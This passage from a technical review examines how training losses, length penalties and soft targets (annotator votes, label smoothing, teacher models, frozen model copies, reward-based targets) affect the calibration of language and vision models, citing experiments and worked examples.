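On 2,986 held-out questions, the 4-billion-parameter model had a raw calibration error of 9.0 points before this training. When the length penalty began at 512 tokens, training with the Brier score reduced the error to 7.0 points, and training with the weighted score reduced it to 6.3. With the weighted score, starting the penalty at 3,072 tokens gave an error of 8.1 points, and removing the penalty gave 9.4. Changing the length penalty, which does not depend on the predicted probabilities, therefore made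 a bigger difference than switching between the two proper scores. After temperature scaling, all of these runs had errors between 2.4 and 3.2 points.

### Differences without any change of reward

Some variation in calibration comes from neither the reward nor the sampling. *SanSi* trains several models on the same 12,800 items with a strictly proper loss, the sum of cross-entropy and the Brier score, which it computes exactly. Most targets are hard labels, but questions without enough evidence have a uniform target, and some others have the distribution of human annotators' answers.

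Two models of the same shape, each trained with three seeds on the same data and with the same loss, had almost the same accuracy (58.4% and 58.6%). SmolLM2-1.7B had an ECE of 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0 between seeds, while Ouro-1.4B had 13.7, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The choice of starting model therefore shifted ECE by nearly 7 points.

The amount of computation may also have mattered. Ouro can apply its layers repeatedly before it answers, and *SanSi* trains it to do so up to eight times. The ECE rose from 8.2 points after three rounds to 9.3 after eight, because the model's confidence kept rising after most of its answers had stopped changing. The standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 points are about as large as the increase, so this is modest evidence at best that more computation worsens calibration.

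Changing the loss had a smaller effect. Qwen3.5-4B had an ECE of 11.3 points under *SanSi*'s loss and 11.9 under an existing recipe that uses cross-entropy alone. The two losses have the same optimum, which is consistent with the close results, but the recipes also differ in other settings.

### Do the results conflict?

Sampling worsened calibration by 1.4 points in *StartLux-Decision*'s model and by little or nothing in the vision models. A worsening of 1.4 points is just inside the 95% interval for the 0.85-billion-parameter vision model but outside it for the 8.4-billion-parameter one. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since the StartLux model is between the two in size, although *SanSi*'s results show that models of similar size can behave very differently.

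A more likely explanation is the sampled reward itself. Under the log-ratio reward, the sampling noise vanishes as the prediction approaches the target. StartLux's objective scores the model against recorded answers, and its updates stay noisy even at the optimum. The biomedical models also had noisy updates and showed no loss of calibration after scaling, but their training included exact cross-entropy as well. Seed variation alone could also explain the difference of 1.4 points between two runs, which is smaller than the standard deviation that *SanSi* found for SmolLM2.

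The studies agree on the larger effects. Within lists of a few options, replacing an exact slope with an unbiased estimate changed calibration error by about a point or less in the experiments with several seeds. Dropping −log p_a from the reward changed it by 24 points, and dropping the frozen model's uncertainty from the target changed it by 12. The exception is Qwen3-VL's written answers, where sampling may have worsened calibration by several points.

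All the runs with the reward log q_a sampled their answers, and none computed Σ_a p_a log q_a exactly, although that would take no more work than computing KL(p‖q). The log-ratio runs used the same kind of sampling without becoming overconfident, so sampling alone is not enough to cause the collapse. The derivation implies that the reward would cause it even without sampling, but these studies did not test this on a trained network.

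## Where soft targets come from and when they fail

A proper score moves a model's prediction towards whatever target the team supplies, even if the target's spread doesn't reflect real frequencies. The source of that spread therefore matters as much as the score. In the CORE experiments by Noh and colleagues, for example, training towards the smoothed label alone made calibration much worse.

### Votes by human annotators

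When many people label the same item, their votes form a distribution, and a team can train a model on that distribution instead of the majority answer. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two approaches on sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other, politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. They trained a small classifier on frozen text or image features and tuned its settings separately for each kind of target.

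Training on the votes lowered the KL divergence from the votes to the predictions by 13%, 16% and 32% on the three datasets. The paper gives 32% as the average, but these figures average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The models also became more uncertain where people disagreed. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

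Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their votes are the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. This holds if the question is what people would say, but for the customer's message, the question is what the customer wants. An annotator who tries to be right will choose "refund", the most likely option. If all 100 annotators do so, the vote shares are (1, 0, 0), although 40% of these customers want something else.

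Having few votes causes another problem. If each message got five votes drawn from q, 59% of the messages would get no vote for "invoice", so their targets would give it zero probability. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested the effect of having few votes on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. Their main measure was the cross-entropy between all the votes and the prediction, where lower is better. Soft targets gave 0.510 when made from all the votes and 0.586 when made from five. Drawing one of the five votes at random for each pass through the data gave 0.560, even though sampled labels have the same average objective as soft ones. Perhaps the changing labels made the errors in the five-vote targets harder to fit.

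### Repeated outcomes

If a situation can be repeated, a team can count outcomes instead of collecting opinions. *Start Classifying* (2026) studies critics, models that predict how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. To test them, it has a language model continue the same partial solution 256 times and counts the successes. If the true success rate is 60%, the rate estimated this way is typically off by about 3 percentage points. The estimate applies to one version of the language model, so further training can make it out of date.

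### One label per input

Most inputs appear once, with one label. A network that can memorise those labels may come to predict the label of every training example with near certainty, even under the log score.

Such a network would approach certainty in "refund" on 60% of many differently worded versions of the customer's message, "fault" on 30% and "invoice" on 10%. Suppose it then answers each new message like one memorised message chosen at random from that group. It would be right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time at 100% confidence, an ECE of 54 points, without a 1/0 reward or sampled answers.

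In 2017, Guo and colleagues pointed out that calibration error tends to grow as networks become more complex and more accurate. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, attribute networks' overconfidence to cross-entropy, which never reaches zero on a hard label and so keeps raising the top logit.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh recently ran a cleaner test. They drew hard labels from the votes on each photograph and varied how many passes each label was kept for, out of 200 passes through the data. Drawing new labels for every pass gave a cross-entropy of 0.503. Keeping each label for 5, 10 or 50 passes gave 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively. Cross-entropy worsened at each step for all five seeds, even though every label still came from the right distribution.

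Keeping labels for 50 passes leaves only four draws per photograph, so having fewer labels explains some of the damage. But five votes, redrawn for every pass, gave 0.560, so most of the remaining damage probably comes from showing the network the same label long enough for it to fit that label.

Decision models can also become very overconfident when trained on hard labels, though the cause is less clear. When Noh and colleagues trained their smallest model with cross-entropy on the original questions, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 66.6% and ECE from 5.6 points to 21.3. When they trained on a separate set of everyday questions and kept the same test, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, but ECE reached 17.5. If the original-question run used four items per step, as CORE did, the model saw each item about once and had little chance to memorise items through repetition. In that case, hard labels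 may also raise confidence through the parameters that all questions share.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) credits to a 2016 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, softens a hard label without any extra data. It takes a share ε of the probability and divides it equally among all K options:

q_k = (1 − ε) h_k + ε / K

Here h is the one-hot label. With K = 3 and ε = 0.1, the labelled option gets 0.9 + 0.033 = 0.933 and each of the others gets 0.033. If the model fits each record separately, or if the label is always the most common answer, the optimal prediction is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) for both easy and hard questions.

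This is an interior point, but it doesn't show which messages are difficult. The firm that pays $10 for a wrong reply and $3 for a check would calculate an expected cost of $0.67 for every message and never check any, although the ambiguous ones cost it $4 each on average.

If labels come from q and the model averages them, the optimal prediction is 0.9q plus 0.033 for each option. For the customer's message that is (0.573, 0.303, 0.123), which is close to q. A message with a 99% chance of being a refund request would get 92.4%. Predictions still differ between messages because the labels do, and the smoothing only makes the model underconfident.

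Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found this pattern when they smoothed majority labels. Smoothing made the model less overconfident overall but worse at telling clear photographs from ambiguous ones. ECE fell from 7.0 points to 6.0, and the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the votes fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Training on the votes themselves gave an ECE of 1.9 points and a correlation of 0.39.

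Developers of language models still have a practical reason to use label smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that training open models to follow instructions made their calibration significantly worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same in every language tested. Smoothing helped preserve calibration in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but it helped much less in some settings. They link this difference to the sizes of a model's internal representation and vocabulary.

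### A teacher model

In distillation, a team trains a "student" model to match the probabilities of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Unlike smoothed labels, the teacher's probabilities can differ between easy and hard questions, but the student also learns the teacher's errors. If the teacher always answers the customer's message with (0.9, 0.075, 0.025), cross-entropy to the teacher is lowest when the student predicts exactly those probabilities.

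Kim and colleagues describe an overconfident teacher as a mixture of a calibrated prediction and a one-hot one. The teacher above is 25% q and 75% certainty in "refund". If the training loss weights the teacher and the recorded label equally, then on a record labelled "refund", 87.5% of the weight is on a one-hot target and 12.5% is on q, whereas a calibrated teacher wouldLeave half on each.

Their formula assumes that the teacher's most probable answer is the recorded one, which is false for 40% of these messages. Averaged over labels drawn from q, the optimum is (0.75, 0.19, 0.06), so the labels correct half of the teacher's error, which would otherwise remain in full.

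Researchers trained two student networks on the predictions of 17 teachers, using photographs in 100 classes, to see how much a teacher's calibration matters. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% and 56%. Softening the teacher with temperature scaling raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points across six pairs of similar networks. These results concern the students' accuracy, so they show that sharp targets carry less useful information, but not how much overconfidence the students inherited.

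*Trust the uncertain teacher*, a 2026 paper on distillation, warns that temperature-scaled targets can still be too sharp and pass wrong peaks to the student. Another method, mixup, trains on blends of two images. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that students trained this way inherited a teacher's good calibration and partly corrected a teacher's overconfidence.

Discarding the teacher's spread of probabilities worsens overconfidence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared language models trained on the teacher's full distribution with models trained only on its most probable token. The latter were more confident than their teachers at every level of teacher confidence, except with the largest teachers.

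A student that matched a good teacher exactly would be just as well calibrated, but a smaller student may not be able to match it. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that a student can reproduce a teacher's ranking of the answers and still be poorly calibrated. Agents take many steps, so a student's mistakes can also lead it into situations that its teacher rarely met. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller agents as "largely untested".

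A teacher may also have information that the student lacks. Suppose the teacher reads the order history and gives 98% to what each customer wants, while the student sees only the message. With cross-entropy, the student learns the average of the teacher's probabilities and gives "refund" 59%. With KL(p‖q), which averages the logarithms of those probabilities instead, the optimum is 74%. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from answers it generates itself. It identifies this kind of information gap as a reason students can become more capable and more overconfident at the same time.

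### A copy of the model itself

Noh and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model as part of their target. The copy needs no labels, and the spread of its predictions reflects how uncertain the model was before training. This works well only if the copy is reasonably calibrated, as their smallest model was.

Soft targets preserve the model's original uncertainty only if the copy of the model used to compute them stays frozen. Suppose a team used CORE's mixture, 30% smoothed label and 70% model, but recomputed the model's part after every round. The frozen model in the earlier example gave "refund" a probability of 0.20, so the first target is 0.43. If training matches each target, the second is 0.59, the tenth is 0.945, and the sequence approaches 0.967, the value in the smoothed label. The original uncertainty disappears even though every target is soft.

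Repeatedly copying the target from the model's own predictions doesn't by itself make those predictions more confident. When the target equals the current prediction, the slope is zero, so the prediction doesn't change. If something else makes the predictions more confident, the next round's targets will be more confident too.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) tested this with a language model that learns from a copy of itself. Moving the copy 5% of the way towards the current model at each update gave worse results than freezing it, and shortened responses more sharply. The paper interprets this as a feedback loop in which a more confident model becomes a more confident teacher. This experiment measured performance and response length, so the evidence for rising confidence is indirect.

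*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows theoretically that rewards built from a model's own outputs also sharpen its initial distribution. This helps if the model's confidence matches correctness and reinforces its errors if it doesn't. The frozen model above gave the customer's message probabilities of (0.2, 0.45, 0.35), so sharpening would push that prediction to certainty in "fault".

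### Targets built from rewards

Qu and colleagues build their target from rewards. Their method, Listwise Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers to one question and computes

w_k ∝ exp(R_k / τ + s_k)

where R_k is the reward of answer k, s_k is the log of how far the model's probability for that answer has moved since sampling, and τ is a temperature. At the start of an update every s_k is zero, so the target depends only on the rewards and the temperature. The method then computes the divergence between target and model over the whole group, where ordinary policy gradient only approximates such a step.

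The spread of this target reflects the choice of τ. Suppose 2 of 16 sampled answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Qu and colleagues borrow three temperatures from existing methods, and these give very different targets:

| Temperature | Value | Target probability for the two right answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 28% |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.33 | 75% |
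| Mean of the rewards | 0.125 | 99.8% |

All three targets are soft, but none is an estimate of how often an answer is right. The target would equal q only if the rewards already contained q, for example with a reward of log q_a, a temperature of 1 and equal starting probabilities. Other temperatures would give powers of q, as entropy bonuses do. The target also changes each round, because each round starts from the latest model.

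With KL(w‖p) as the divergence, the method was still more likely in all 15 comparisons to get at least one of several answers right than the matching policy-gradient method, and its answers generally stayed more varied during training. But the experiments did not measure calibration.

### Smoothing over ordered bins

On a numerical scale, a target can spread probability to neighbouring values. *Start Classifying* trains critics that predict a distribution over 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1 and use its mean as the chance of success. A one-hot target puts all the probability in the bin that contains the observed result, while the Gaussian target spreads it along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.009, a result at the centre of a bin puts about 50% in that bin and 23% in each neighbouring bin.

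The table shows how well Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, did after training with each critic. Accuracy is an average over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Critic's target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88% |
| Success or failure, two bins | 15.50% |
| One-hot | 14.86% |
| Two-hot (split between two neighbouring bins) | 17.55% |
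| Gaussian, σ = 0.009 | 18.74% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.012 | 17.00% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.024 | 16.48% |

The one-hot result shows that adding bins is not enough. The paper suggests a plausible but incomplete explanation: one-hot targets push predictions towards the corners of the simplex, where learning becomes harder, and smoothing keeps them in the interior. Accuracy fell as σ grew, whereas it should have risen if only distance from the corners mattered.

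The optimum doesn't have to be a corner with one-hot targets either. If a partial solution succeeds 60% of the time, the targets average to 40% in the bin for 0 and 60% in the bin for 1, with a mean of about 0.6. Gaussian targets average to two narrow bells with the same weights and nearly the same mean. The split between the bells reflects real uncertainty, while the developer chooses the width of each bell. The Gaussian critic's ECE was 18% lower than the squared-error critic's, but the paper compares the calibration of only these two, so something other than the smoothing may explain the difference.

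### Do soft targets hold back what a model could learn?

The objection that soft targets cap confidence and so discard knowledge applies to label smoothing, but not to a target equal to q. With three options and ε = 0.1, label smoothing gives no answer a target above 93.3%, even when the answer is certain. A target equal to q can reach 100%, because q gives a certain answer all of the probability.

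The objection is stronger when the spread comes from ignorance than when it comes from ambiguity. More training won't make the customer's message less ambiguous, so the target should keep that uncertainty unless the model gets more information, such as the order history. But a model can learn to solve an arithmetic problem. If the frozen copy assigns 60% to the right answer out of three, CORE's target assigns it 0.3 × 0.967 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 71%. A model that learned to solve the problem every time and matched its target would still assign the right answer 71%.

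Results from the 8.4-billion-parameter vision model suggest that this lowers accuracy. CORE was 77.2% accurate, while LLM-as-Jev, whose target is roughly half label and half frozen model, was at least 78.0% accurate without a significantly different ECE. Some of the uncertainty that CORE kept was probably ignorance that the labels could have removed. Cross-entropy on the labels alone removed too much uncertainty. When Noh and colleagues used it to train on CORE's versions of the questions, the ECE was 12.0 points, against 2.3 for CORE.

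Accuracy on new questions can help show whether a soft target reflects ignorance or real ambiguity. If a model is right on 95% of the questions where it reports 71%, the target is keeping its reported confidence low because of ignorance that training has already removed. When the target comes from human votes, a team can give annotators more time or ask experts. If the votes then converge, the earlier disagreement came from ignorance, but if the disagreement persists, the question is more likely to be ambiguous.

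### When a soft target removes the pressure towards certainty

How a program uses the target also matters. Rewarding tokens with a specialist model's log-probability reduces variety. To counter this, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for tokens that the specialist rates as more probable than a general model does, and made the bonus smaller for tokens the specialist already rates as highly probable. Variety fell more slowly in their training runs. But both models are fixed, so each token's reward is still constant and the best prediction still puts all its probability on one token.

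The bonus can change which option the optimal prediction is certain of. Suppose the specialist assigns the three options probabilities q, the general model assigns them (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and both constants in the bonus are 1. The rewards are then −0.63 for "refund", −0.43 for "fault" and −2.30 for "invoice", so the optimum moves from certainty in "refund" to certainty in "fault".

A soft target keeps the optimum away from a vertex under the conditions marked "interior" in the table. Calibration requires more.

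| Condition | Needed for | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The program scores the whole prediction against the target, or subtracts log p from a log q reward | Interior | Rewarding sampled answers by their target probability favours a vertex |
| The target gives every possible option some probability | Interior | With few votes, rare options get zero |
| The same input keeps its spread, through a soft target or fresh labels | Interior | A model that memorises one fixed label approaches a vertex |
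| The target does not follow the model's own growing confidence | Interior | The target sharpens from round to round |
| The spread matches outcome frequencies, given what the model can see | Calibration | Smoothed labels hide difficulty, and overconfident teachers pass on their errors |
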